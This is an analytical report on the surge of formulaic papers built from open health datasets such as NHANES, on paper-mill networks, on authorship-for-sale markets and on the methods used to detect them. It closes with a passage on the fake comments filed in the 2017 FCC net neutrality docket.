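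In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) identified 341 papers, in 147 journals, that used NHANES to link a single predictor to a health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

To write such a paper, an author picks a predictor (vitamin D, for instance), a disease (depression) and a range of survey years. Most of the papers use the same statistical method, with adjustments for factors such as age, sex and smoking. The choice of years matters because a link absent from the full data may appear in part of it. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation, and only four used all the available years. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018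 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. A reader can't tell whether the authors tried other ranges first.

### How separate papers add up to false discoveries

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If someone tests 700 variables against depression and none is really connected to it, about 35 will still be significant by chance. Mainous suspects that some groups build a matrix of NHANES variables and test every pair for correlation. Seven hundred variables form about 245,000 pairs, and about 12,000 of those would be significant by chance alone.

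A researcher who tests many predictors in one study is expected to correct for this by setting a stricter limit. When 28 teams publish one predictor each, no single paper seems to need a correction. Suchak and colleagues found 28 NHANES papers that each linked something to depression, and they applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction as if one team had run all 28 tests. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

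$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{28\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{28}\right)} \approx \frac{0.05\,k}{110}$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. Here $k$ was 13, so 15 of the 28 findings failed.

That number depends heavily on the sum in the denominator, which allows for tests that are related to one another. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves the sum out and would have kept all 28 findings, because even the weakest had a p-value of 0.044. But 28 is only the number of tests that ended in a paper, and nobody knows how many others the teams ran. Including the sum has the same effect as applying the common correction to 110 tests, a believable number for a survey with 700 variables. The stricter result therefore seems closer to the truth, though it can't show which findings are false. Physical activity appears in two of the 28 papers, and it fails the stricter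 correction in one and passes in the other.

The correction also doesn't help when a link is real but has another explanation. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes an NHANES analysis in which the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. Three simpler papers that reported the link as a finding have 15 times as many citations.

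### The same study six times

Maupin and colleagues also looked for NHANES papers that tested the same predictor against the same outcome in essentially the same population. They found 411, of which 12 appeared in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Six papers in one year linked a score for diet and lifestyle to chronic kidney disease.

Text matching would probably not have stopped these papers. As a trial, the researchers had chatbots rewrite published NHANES papers and altered the numbers to fit a slightly different group of participants. Each of the three manuscripts took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker matched no more than 5% of any manuscript to a single source, a level editors normally accept.

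Coincidence explains more of the surge in repeated studies than Maupin and colleagues allow. They see no plausible explanation except mills selling the same work to different customers. Their search covered 217 predictors and 162 outcomes, or about 35,000 combinations, and 3,465 papers used one of these. If the combinations had been picked at random, about 325 papers would have shared one with at least one other paper, nearly all of them in pairs. Of the 411 repeated papers, 190 were in pairs, so coincidence alone could explain those.

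The other 221 were in groups of three to six. Random choice would put only about 16 in groups of that size, so something steered many authors to the same questions. It could have been a mill, but a newly fashionable health score would have a similar effect.

### Forecasting the expected number

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) extended the count to 36 health and biomedical datasets in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They used OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, to count the articles that named each dataset in the title or abstract. They dropped four datasets with too few papers and one that was too new. For the other 31, they used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast those for 2023 to 2025.

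Their forecasting method, ARIMA, predicts the change from one year to the next. If $\Delta y_t$ is the change in year $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of it that the model failed to predict, then

$$\Delta y_t = \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The first term carries over part of last year's growth, and the second adjusts for last year's error. The program fits $\phi$ and $\theta$ to the past. It also gives a range that should contain the true count 95% of the time if nothing has changed. This range widens with each year ahead.

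In 2025, nine datasets had more papers than their forecast ranges predicted. Together they had 23,005 papers, up from 7,655 in 2022. The 2025 total was 11,577 above the forecast, which already allowed for about 50% growth from 2022.

The ranges are rough because nine yearly counts are very few for fitting such a model. Testing 31 datasets also creates the same multiple-comparison problem that the formulaic papers have. Even if nothing had changed, about one dataset in 40, or roughly one of the 31, would exceed its range by chance. Nine datasets exceeded theirs, and most of the increases are large.

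| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 | Share of titles with a typical word, 2022 and 2025 | Last authors in the country that grew most, 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other health statistics | 17.4 times | "trends": 20%, 69% | Pakistan: 1, 553 |
| TriNetX | Patient records | 8.0 times | "cohort": 11%, 24% | United States: 205, 1,309 |
| FAERS | Reports of drug side effects | 5.6 times | "safety": 7%, 20% | China: 102, 843 |
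| FinnGen | Finnish genetic data | 5.5 times | "causal": 17%, 31% | China: 76, 569 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2 times | "trends": 13%, 27% | China: 427, 2,389 |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9 times | "association": 16%, 28% | China: 442, 1,208 |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4 times | "association": 26%, 41% | China: 856, 4,043 |
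| UK Biobank | British health and genetic data | 2.3 times | "risk": 29%, 33% | China: 463, 1,596 |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | 2.3 times | "mortality": 18%, 31% | China: 381, 1,017 |

### Titles, countries and genomics

A surge of good research would probably cover varied questions, so Spick and colleagues checked whether titles had become more alike by comparing how often each word appeared in them in 2022 and 2025. They ran the same check on papers that mention genomics, a mature field that adopted stricter standards after its own wave of unreliable findings. No word's frequency in the genomics titles changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. In eight of the nine datasets, some words rose by more than ten points, but in UK Biobank the largest rise was four. UK Biobank has also released new data over the years, so the case for exploitation is weakest there.

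For the earlier NHANES count, Suchak and colleagues searched only for papers with "NHANES" in the title. The share of NHANES papers that name the survey in their titles doubled between 2022 and 2025, so some of the rise the team found must come from this change. It can't explain all of the rise, because the wider count also more than doubled.

The number of genomics papers grew 1.4-fold from 2022 to 2025, and the median dataset grew 1.2-fold. This makes it unlikely that the nine surges come from something that affects all of science, such as OpenAlex indexing more journals or chatbots speeding up everyone's writing. It doesn't rule out causes specific to a dataset, like a new release or easier software.

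China's share of papers from the nine datasets rose from 27% to 45%. The rise is equally consistent with mills selling papers to Chinese hospital doctors under pressure to publish and with those doctors learning to do the analyses themselves. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, point out that open data allow young researchers in poorer countries to do work they could never have paid for, and warn editors against judging such papers by where they come from. The growth in TriNetX papers doesn't fit the usual picture of mills, because it was mostly in the United States and centred on medical schools, and many of the papers were for conferences.

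### Mills or newcomers

The timing is some evidence that the surges didn't happen only because chatbots made papers easier to write. ChatGPT became available in late 2022, and if that were the whole cause, papers from all the datasets should have surged together. Papers using NHANES, FinnGen and Global Burden of Disease rose above their earlier trends in 2023, but those using FAERS did so in 2024, and the biggest jumps for TriNetX and CDC WONDER came in 2025. That looks more like people discovering one dataset after another and reusing a method. Most of the CDC WONDER papers used the same program and the same steps. But a method can spread through a mill, an online tutorial or a colleague, and Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mill's coordinated production from many individuals working separately with chatbots.

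The excess also can't identify which papers are bad, because it is a difference between two totals. Even if every paper above the forecast were worthless and every expected one were sound, a randomly chosen 2025 paper using these nine datasets would have only an even chance of being worthless. The true proportion could be lower if many newcomers do careful work, or higher if mills were already using these datasets before 2023.

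The text classifier that Scancar and colleagues built may not be a good way to find the bad papers, because it was trained largely on gene and laboratory research on cancer. Its low flag rate in epidemiology may only mean that it misses papers that follow this template.

Some faults do show up in individual papers. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs NHANES, lists several for reviewers. One is ignoring the fact that the survey recruits people in selected areas instead of at random across the whole country. According to NCHS (2026), an analysis with this fault will overstate its precision and may find differences that aren't there. A reviewer can check for the mistake without knowing whether a mill or a beginner made it.

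### Limits on open-dataset papers

Publishers have mostly responded with policies that cover these papers as a group. PLOS and Frontiers announced in 2025 that they would no longer consider papers that rely on open health datasets alone. In *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets*, Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) explain that PLOS journals now reject these papers automatically unless they include further work that validates the results, such as an experiment. PLOS still describes rigorous studies of this kind as important for measuring how common a disease is and for generating hypotheses.

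Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, quote the editor-in-chief of *PLOS One* as saying that the rejection rate for formulaic papers based on open health datasets rose from 40% to 94%. They worry about harm to exploratory research and to beginners, whose weak methods can be mistaken for a sign of bad intent.

Of 100 such papers, the journal used to accept 60 and now accepts six. Even if half of the 60 were worthless, the journal would now be turning away at least 24 of the 30 sound ones, assuming that submissions have stayed about the same. Their authors can try other journals or do the extra work. But adding an experiment is hardest for researchers who chose public data because they couldn't afford a laboratory, while a mill that already fabricates experiments can add one cheaply.

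The *Journal of Global Health* asks for declarations instead. Under rules that Rudan and colleagues introduced, authors must list every paper each of them has drawn from large public datasets in the past three years. They must also cite similar studies of the same data, explain how they corrected for multiple testing and disclose any use of chatbots. *Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* objects that a chatbot can write these explanations too. That is a serious problem for a statement of why the study is original, but less so for a list of publications, which an editor can check. An author who lists 15 such papers in three years will stand out, even if no single paper does.

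Another option is to restrict access to the data. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, favour systems like UK Biobank's, where researchers apply for access and state their aims in advance. But in their own audit of 321 UK Biobank papers on topics common in formulaic papers, 7% had no apparent valid application number and 25% had drifted substantially from the stated aims. CHARLS and MIMIC also require applications or credentials, but papers using them still surged.

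Closing the data would also remove a safeguard. Lumbard and Routledge argue in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (2025) that shared data let outsiders find inconsistencies and implausible patterns. A sceptical reader of an NHANES paper can download the survey data and repeat the analysis with all the years included.

### Whether production moved elsewhere

Byrne and Stender (2025) predicted in *More science friction for less science fiction* that authors and mills would move to other datasets once they had exhausted NHANES. Maupin and colleagues suspected that the publishers' limits had diverted low-quality papers instead of reducing them.

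Production has spread, but the limits didn't start it. The number of FAERS papers rose sharply in 2024, before PLOS and Frontiers acted. PLOS described its new policy in September 2025, when most papers published that year had probably already been submitted. Spick and colleagues also found no sign that authors were abandoning one dataset as they took up another, which is the pattern displacement would produce.

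Their counts end in 2025, too early to show much about the effect of the limits. If the limits divert papers to other data, NHANES papers should fall in 2026 while papers from less familiar datasets rise. If authors only switch publishers, the NHANES total will hardly change, but fewer of the papers will appear in PLOS and Frontiers journals. A fall everywhere would suggest that the limits had worked. It could also mean that authors had stopped naming the dataset in the title and abstract, the fields searched, which is an easy way for a mill to avoid being counted.

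### A steady past and a fair comparison

A forecast needs several years of fairly steady counts. Spick and colleagues had to leave out All of Us, a US health research programme, because it opened to researchers only in late 2020. Its papers grew 6.9-fold between 2022 and 2025, but without a longer history nobody can say how much of that was the normal growth of a new resource. A long surge also makes later forecasts less reliable. If analysts include 2023 to 2025 in the baseline, the surge becomes part of the expected level, and if they end the baseline in 2022, the forecast becomes less certain every year.

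The comparison series should resemble the suspect one as closely as possible. Genomics is a broad field, while each suspect series covers a single dataset. Spick and colleagues' figures include a closer match for CHARLS, the Chinese survey of older people. The United States and Europe have similar surveys, HRS and SHARE, which researchers must register to use. Paper counts for both stayed level from 2022 to 2025, while the count for CHARLS nearly tripled. Chatbots were available to users of all three, so the cause must be more specific to CHARLS or to the people who use it. A regulator who sees an unusual number of comments on a proposed rule will rarely have such a close match, or any earlier counts for the same proposal.

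## Networks of authors, editors and sellers

Connections among authors, editors and sellers can sometimes show whether a surge of papers comes from a mill or from many beginners working separately. A mill has to sell authorship and get its papers past editors, which leaves traces in advertisements, author lists and editorial records.

### Editors with too many retractions

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether some editors accept fraudulent papers more often than chance would explain. Their main case was *PLOS One*, which names the editor who accepted each article. In total, 18,329 editors had accepted the journal's 276,956 published articles, 702 of which the journal had retracted.

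An honest editor can have several retractions through bad luck, a heavy workload or serving in a year when retractions were common. To allow for this, the test gives each paper the journal's retraction rate for the year it came out. Suppose an editor accepted $n$ papers with rates $p_1$ to $p_n$, and the journal later retracted $k$ of them. Then

$$\text{expected retractions} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\text{-value} = P(X \ge k)$$

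where $X$ is the number of retractions that chance would produce, as if each paper were the toss of a coin with its own bias.

Suppose the retraction rate is 0.25% in every year, which is about the journal's average. An editor who accepted 100 papers would then have 0.25 retractions on average. About 2.6% of such editors would have two or more by bad luck, or nearly 500 people if all 18,329 editors had accepted that many papers, so two retractions are no reason to suspect anybody. Only about six in a million would have five or more by bad luck, so five retractions are a reason for suspicion.

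Richardson and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, set so that chance should explain no more than about 5% of the flags. The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for papers with PubPeer comments. They then tested authors in the same way and found 21 whose papers had gone unusually often to the editors flagged for retractions. *PLOS One* is supposed to assign editors at random, but authors can recommend one.

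Forty-five editors stood out for the papers they accepted or for sending their own papers to flagged colleagues. They made up 0.25% of all editors and accepted 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that *PLOS One* retracted. One group of editors, who worked in four countries and served between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal later retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, with almost identical notices. It isn't unusual for an editor to accept one paper by a researcher abroad, so the group becomes visible only when someone combines the records.

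Some of the clustering may come from how journals investigate. A publisher that suspects an editor will probably re-examine everything the editor accepted, and so find more to retract than among papers nobody rechecked. An honest editor in a field that mills favour may also accept more bad papers than average. The team could test for this field effect only in cell biology, which has the most retractions, and the results held. Neither explanation accounts for editors sending their own papers to one another.

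Acceptance speed was less informative. The test flagged 88 editors for accepting too many papers within 30 days, but only seven authors sent papers to them unusually often. *PLOS One* had once encouraged editors to work fast, so editors who decided quickly could simply have been following instructions.

The team found similar patterns elsewhere, including at ten Hindawi journals, where 53 editors had too many retractions. They also examined conference proceedings published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE doesn't provide organisers' names in an easily machine-readable form, so the researchers treated each conference as one editor. Of 19,969 conferences, 84 had too many retractions and 183 had too many papers with tortured phrases. At least seven conference series that ran for three years or more had too many such papers every year, which suggests a lasting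 problem with the organisers.

### Papers that share images

Image-matching software and volunteers find pairs of papers that contain the same image. Richardson and colleagues built a network from pairs reported on PubPeer, with a link between any two papers that shared an image. They kept only groups of at least 30 connected papers, checked five random links in each, and dropped the group if any of the five was not a shared image. That left 20 groups with 2,213 papers and 4,188 links, and the largest group had 622 papers. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers.

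The team then used a program to divide the groups into modules, which are sets of papers with similar patterns of links. If a mill makes papers in batches from a fixed stock of images, the papers in a module should come out at about the same time and with the same few publishers. Richardson and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the module's papers published in year $i$. The entropy is 0 if all the papers appeared in one year and 3 if they were spread evenly over eight. In nearly all modules, the papers were far more concentrated in time than a random mixture would be, and the same was true of publishers.

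This fits their theory that a mill works with a broker who can place a batch of papers at a journal. Part of the concentration could also come from where people looked, because a volunteer who finds one duplicate may go on to check the rest of the journal. But one careless laboratory would be unlikely to produce 622 connected papers.

### A seller that changes journals

Some sellers advertise the journals they can get a paper into. One business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), guarantees publication in journals listed on its website. Using archived copies of the site, Richardson and colleagues found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and that it included 188 different journals over that time.

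Many buyers need a journal indexed in Scopus or Web of Science, which employers use to decide which papers count. Scopus later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020, but only 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. In May 2021 ARDA dropped a group of journals that Scopus had recently removed and replaced them with new ones, a practice the researchers call "journal hopping".

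A seller can exaggerate, so a journal's presence on the list doesn't prove that its editors cooperate. The journals' contents are better evidence. One journal about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts. In five journals the team examined in full, between 34% and 98.7% of the articles fell outside the journal's subject.

Removing a journal from an index hurts the journal more than the seller. Scopus and Web of Science each remove about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

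Richardson and colleagues also estimated that the number of suspected mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all papers. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold in six years, retracted papers 3.5-fold and all papers 1.3-fold. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) takes its title from a co-author's description of the effort to keep up.

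The growth rate is much less certain than the results about editors. It comes from lists of papers caught so far, so it reflects changes in both fraud and how hard people looked for it. The researchers extrapolated the trend from 2020 onwards, so the rate doesn't measure the effect of chatbots.

### Matching advertisements to papers

Sellers' advertisements can link a paper to a mill without any analysis of its text. In *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, Abalkina compared 1,063 offers from a Russian company with published papers and found at least 451 probable matches. An earlier version of that study, Abalkina (2021), estimated that the authorship slots the company offered from 2019 to 2021 were worth 6.5 million US dollars.

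In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina and colleagues did the same for IEEE conferences on a larger scale. They collected offers from more than 200 channels on Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook. According to China Science Daily, the offers dated from 2021 to 2025 and contained 4,407 different titles. The researchers used partly automated methods to find published IEEE papers with the same or nearly the same title, and people then assessed the matches. The first version of the study, in April 2026, found 1,720 papers in 286 conference proceedings, and the revised version found 2,062 in 366. At one conference, 23.51% of the papers matched an advertisement.

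People have to check the matches because technical titles are often alike. Two honest teams could each write a paper called "Crop disease detection using deep learning", and a program that tolerates small differences would match even more pairs. Timing also matters, because a seller who advertises a title before the paper appears must have had some connection with it, while anyone can copy the title of a published paper.

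The researchers also found other oddities in the matched papers. Yagmur Ozturk, a member of the team, said in *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (Berroir, 2026) that co-authors typically worked at different institutions and had never published together before or since. Many papers cited irrelevant work or crammed in too many references at once, and their graphs were uninformative. Since a title match doesn't depend on any of these features, they make it less likely that the matches were coincidences.

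The number of authors was another clue. At some IEEE conferences, up to 73% of papers had exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects that nobody wants to pay to be the seventh author because IEEE's website in effect limits how many names it shows. Rewriting the papers with a language model would not change this pattern.

Fewer than half of the advertised titles led to a match. The others may have found no buyer, failed review, changed title or appeared with another publisher. For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (2026) reports that the first version of the study also found 139 similar papers in other publishers' proceedings. More than 90% of the matched IEEE papers had an author in India, but this is weak evidence of which countries have the most fraud, because the team collected only offers in English. Ozturk expects that searching Chinese social networks would have given somewhat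 different results.

IEEE had retracted only 66 of the papers by August 2026. In October it retracted about 1,400 at once. Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* puts that at less than 0.06% of IEEE's conference papers over six years. China Science Daily counts 1,622 retractions among the 2,062 matched papers, or 79%. IEEE did its own review but started from the researchers' list, so the retractions aren't fully independent confirmation. In the notices, IEEE says only that the papers may have been sold.

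### What prices show

Richardson and colleagues assembled the *BuyTheBy* dataset of 18,710 advertisements and 51,812 dated prices from seven sellers in seven countries. It shows what buyers are willing to pay for, with sellers asking more for places nearer the front of the author list, at least for the first five.

| Place in the author list | Places with a price | Median price in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
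| First | 4,206 | 788 |
| Second | 4,376 | 676 |
| Third | 4,397 | 570 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | 560 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | 420 |
| Sixth | 154 | 463 |

The sellers also stress the journal's indexing and rank. About 64% of the advertisements mention Scopus or one of its measures, and 27% mention Web of Science. Four of the seven sellers never name the journal but often give its index and approximate rank. Many buyers apparently care less about which journal publishes the paper than about whether an employer will give them credit for it.

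These medians don't describe the world market. Two businesses, one in Russia and one in Ukraine, supplied about three quarters of the priced positions, and the researchers chose sellers partly because their advertisements were easy to process. The IEEE papers were much cheaper, with first authorship advertised at 43 to 400 dollars. The prices are also asking prices, and nobody knows how many buyers bargained.

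Prices might one day show whether enforcement works, but *BuyTheBy* doesn't test this. One Indian seller's median price for first authorship of a textbook fell from about $180 to $84 in the second half of 2022. The same seller's price for author places on IEEE conference papers rose twice within about a month in 2024. The dataset doesn't record why either price changed.

Even a price change right after a crackdown would be ambiguous. Mass retractions could lower prices by frightening buyers, or raise the price of the remaining places by closing off conferences. Fewer papers would be sold in either case, so researchers would need sales figures as well as prices. The October 2026 retractions at IEEE would make a good test, but the dataset ends in April 2026.

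### Citations as part of the purchase

A buyer may get citations along with the paper. The October 2026 reports by Rediff and other outlets were based on a study in which Barnett's team ran the cancer classifier on 33,159 papers from 20 leading journals. The classifier flagged 12.3% of them.

许 describes a study that compared the citations received by flagged and unflagged papers published between 2012 and 2023, and looked at where those citations came from. Flagged papers received up to twice as many citations, and the gap was widest in the first few years after publication. They also tended to cite one another. At two journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, 57% of citations came from flagged papers.

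Early citations help a journal because its impact factor depends on how often other papers cite its recent articles. Barnett's team estimated that mill papers raised the second journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21%, depending on the year. An increase of about this size is expected, because if 12.3% of a journal's papers each receive twice the normal number of citations, the journal's average rises by 12.3%.

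Some of the citations may have an innocent explanation. The classifier picks out papers with similar wording, which often concern similar genes, and papers about the same gene have good reason to cite each other. A fair test would compare flagged papers with unflagged ones on the same topic from the same year. The low readership Rediff mentions is harder to explain innocently, because a fashionable topic should attract readers as well as citations.

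### Why better writing doesn't hide the links

*Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* argues that co-author patterns should remain useful as fabrication technology improves. To imitate a normal research team, a mill would have to persuade or pay real academics to join its papers, which might make the business too expensive. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, similarly argues for checking improbable ties between authors and editors now that AI has made manuscripts so cheap to produce.

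The argument is sound but limited. A chatbot can write each of a mill's papers in a different style, but it can't change which editor accepted them or that six strangers bought authorship of one. It also can't delete an advertisement that a researcher has already saved.

But AI can help a mill in other ways. A program could group buyers from the same city and field so their collaboration looks natural. It could also retitle a paper after the sale to defeat title matching.

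Chatbots also let people commit fraud without a mill. A doctor who can produce a formulaic paper from public data in an afternoon doesn't need to buy authorship, so the fraud involves no seller, no strange co-author and possibly no corrupt editor. Network analysis should still work well against mills that adopt AI, but it will miss people who use AI instead of a mill.

### How mills adapt

Sellers must hide from investigators but remain visible to customers, as Retraction Watch's *Hidden hydras* (2024) explains. The article describes searching the web for phrases such as "authorship for sale", as a desperate scientist might, and maps one business's online presence.

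Advertisements have become less useful as evidence because many leave out details. When a seller gives only a journal's index and rank, it is harder to know which journals to search. Mills also change a paper's title after advertising it, and the paper often appears in a different journal from the one advertised. Many advertisements disappear after a few weeks or months.

Some sales take place in private messages. *Experiment* (Peetsalu, 2026) describes an attempt by Estonia's public broadcaster to buy authorship of a paper. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026) reports that sellers advertised in Facebook groups with harmless-sounding names such as "Free Scopus publication and research help". The journalists messaged seven sellers on WhatsApp and received offers within half an hour. Investigators have to pose as customers to see such offers,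 and private chats are much harder to collect in bulk than a public list of titles.

Other sellers change or borrow names. The Russian business in *BuyTheBy* opened a second website. The Ukrainian and Kazakh businesses have almost identical sites but different addresses and phone numbers. The researchers counted them as separate mills because they mostly sell different papers. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentions a company called Springer, unrelated to the publisher, that withdrew an offer to sell authorship after Retraction Watch wrote about it.

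When the Russian business realised that researchers were monitoring its website, it also tried to deceive them by adding 17,763 fake contracts with titles based on papers that other people had already published. The researchers recognised the fakes because the price was zero and the purchase button didn't work, mistakes that a more careful seller could avoid. Fakes outnumbered real offers by more than two to one, so anyone who had only matched titles to published papers would have accused many innocent authors.

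A mill can also recruit an insider. Retraction Watch reported that the Elsevier journal *Computers in Biology and Medicine* retracted 13 papers over suspicious authorship changes and irrelevant citations, including four written by a former editor-in-chief (*Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC*, 2026). It also reported that another Elsevier journal, *Science of the Total Environment*, retracted 165 papers in 2026, most of them for similar authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest (*Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest*, 2026).

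Neither case shows that a mill was involved, since editors can do favours for friends without being paid. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the *PLOS One* editors, some of whom may have belonged to an informal circle rather than a business. A network of people who favour one another therefore isn't necessarily a network of buyers and sellers, though the difference matters little for the journal, because its review process failed either way.

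### Honest people in suspicious networks

A link to a suspicious person is weak evidence that a paper is fraudulent. The 45 *PLOS One* editors accepted about 3,600 articles, and the journal had retracted roughly 210 of them. That rate of nearly 6% is more than 30 times the rate for everyone else's articles, but the journal had not retracted the other 94%. Some of those may be fraudulent papers that nobody has investigated, though most authors had no way of knowing that anything was wrong with their editor. A link to the small group of editors who traded papers is much stronger evidence, because more than half of the articles they accepted were retracted.

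Indirect links are even weaker. In the image network, the average paper shares a picture with about four others, so most pairs of papers in the group of 622 share no picture. An author could be in the group only because someone copied a figure from their genuine paper.

Sometimes the only link is one person's affiliation. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers in which at least one co-author listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected mill, as an affiliation. That affiliation is a good reason to examine the papers, but an investigator can infer very little from it about a co-author who listed only a genuine university.

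Even a matched advertisement doesn't show who paid. It may offer the second to fifth author positions, but some may not have sold, and the first author may not know that a colleague was selling them. Unusual collaborations can be innocent. A doctoral student has no earlier co-authors, so every collaboration looks new, and a real interdisciplinary project can bring together people who never work together again.

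Someone can also plant citations that link a researcher to a suspicious network. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* describes a network of plagiarised preprints that cited real researchers. One of the people who uncovered it warned that someone could automate such citations to discredit a colleague. Authors can't choose who cites them, so receiving suspicious citations should be treated as much weaker evidence of involvement than giving them.

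Investigators therefore have to look at each person separately. They can ask for drafts, data and messages between co-authors, which buyers would find hard to produce. Luigi Longobardi, who oversees publication ethics at IEEE, has called on authors' employers and funders to help with these inquiries, because a publisher usually can't establish who did what in someone else's laboratory.

### Identities, roles and a visible market

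Network analysis depends on knowing whether two records refer to the same person. Many researchers have an ORCID, a permanent number that distinguishes them from others with the same name. But Richardson and colleagues couldn't find one for 91.2% of the named authors in *PLOS One*, so they tested fewer than a tenth of those authors. They matched editors by full name, which can count one person as two or two people as one.

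The method also needs records of who did what. Most journals don't publish editors' names in a form that outsiders can download. Hindawi's owner, Wiley, used to offer such files but has stopped. Outside conference organisers often send IEEE only the finished papers, so IEEE may never receive a submission's history.

Ross (2026) asks in *Who is to blame for a journal's recent glut of retractions?* whether editors who handle hundreds of papers a year can be expected to notice late changes in authorship, or whether publishers should build better systems. A system seems better for this task because it can compare the author lists on the first and final versions of every submission and check whether the editor has written papers with the authors, without relying on an editor who may be complicit.

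Researchers can collect evidence from sellers only while the sellers advertise publicly. They need to save offers quickly, with dates, before the sellers delete them. If researchers publicize their monitoring, sellers can add decoys or move to private chats. But a seller who hides well enough to escape researchers will also lose some customers.

Parts of this method can work outside science, because social platforms keep histories of accounts that act together and some firms openly sell comment campaigns. It is harder to apply to a regulator's docket, because many people comment only once and have no editor or co-author linking them to others.

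## The 2017 net neutrality docket

Some of the simpler screening methods were tried at full scale on public comments before language models could write convincing ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all data alike. The docket received about 22 million comments, and nearly 18 million of them were fake. It took four years to find out where most of the fakes had come from.

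### Comments are not votes

The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that an agency may not base its decision on how many comments favour each side. The agency has to consider the whole record, including data and expert opinion, and respond to the major criticisms when it publishes the final rule. One comment that finds an error in the agency's cost estimate can therefore matter more than a million that only say "repeal it".

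Agencies don't have to find out who sent a comment. In *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), an official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, says agencies fear that identity checks would discourage people from commenting. The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules even though, according to the same official, roughly 13 million comments favored keeping them and 9 million favored repeal.

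Faking comments can still be worthwhile, because a large number of them makes a decision look popular. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, quotes the state's investigation of the docket, which found that the broadband industry's campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

### Duplicates and timestamps

Checks for duplicate comments produced results within weeks. Fortune (2017) reported in May that the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett had found 440,000 copies of one comment opposing the rules, almost 40% of everything filed by then.

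After the comment period closed, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) analysed 21.7 million comments for the Pew Research Center in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*. They treated two comments as the same if their cosine similarity, a score from 0 to 1 based here on the characters each comment used, was at least 0.95. Only 6% of the comments were unique. Seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, and six of them opposed the rules.

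On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. The largest batch, of 475,482 comments, arrived at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July.

Thousands of people acting separately could not have produced these batches, but the largest had an innocent explanation. Almost all of its comments used wording from Battle for the Net, a website that supported the rules. Fight for the Future, the group behind the site, said in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that it had sent the comments in one file through the FCC's bulk upload option, which the agency had encouraged groups to use. The group had an interest in saying so, but Hitlin and colleagues had also written that bulk filing was not inherently wrong. The three largest batches all used versions of this text and made up about 695,000 of the 1.2 million comments in the nine batches. Deleting same-second arrivals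 as fraud would have removed more comments from this campaign than from all the others in those batches combined.

Email addresses gave better clues. An August 2017 study, covered in Next TV's *Survey*, traced 7.75 million comments to a known generator of fake email addresses. Investigators later attributed what were almost certainly the same comments to a student who supported the rules.

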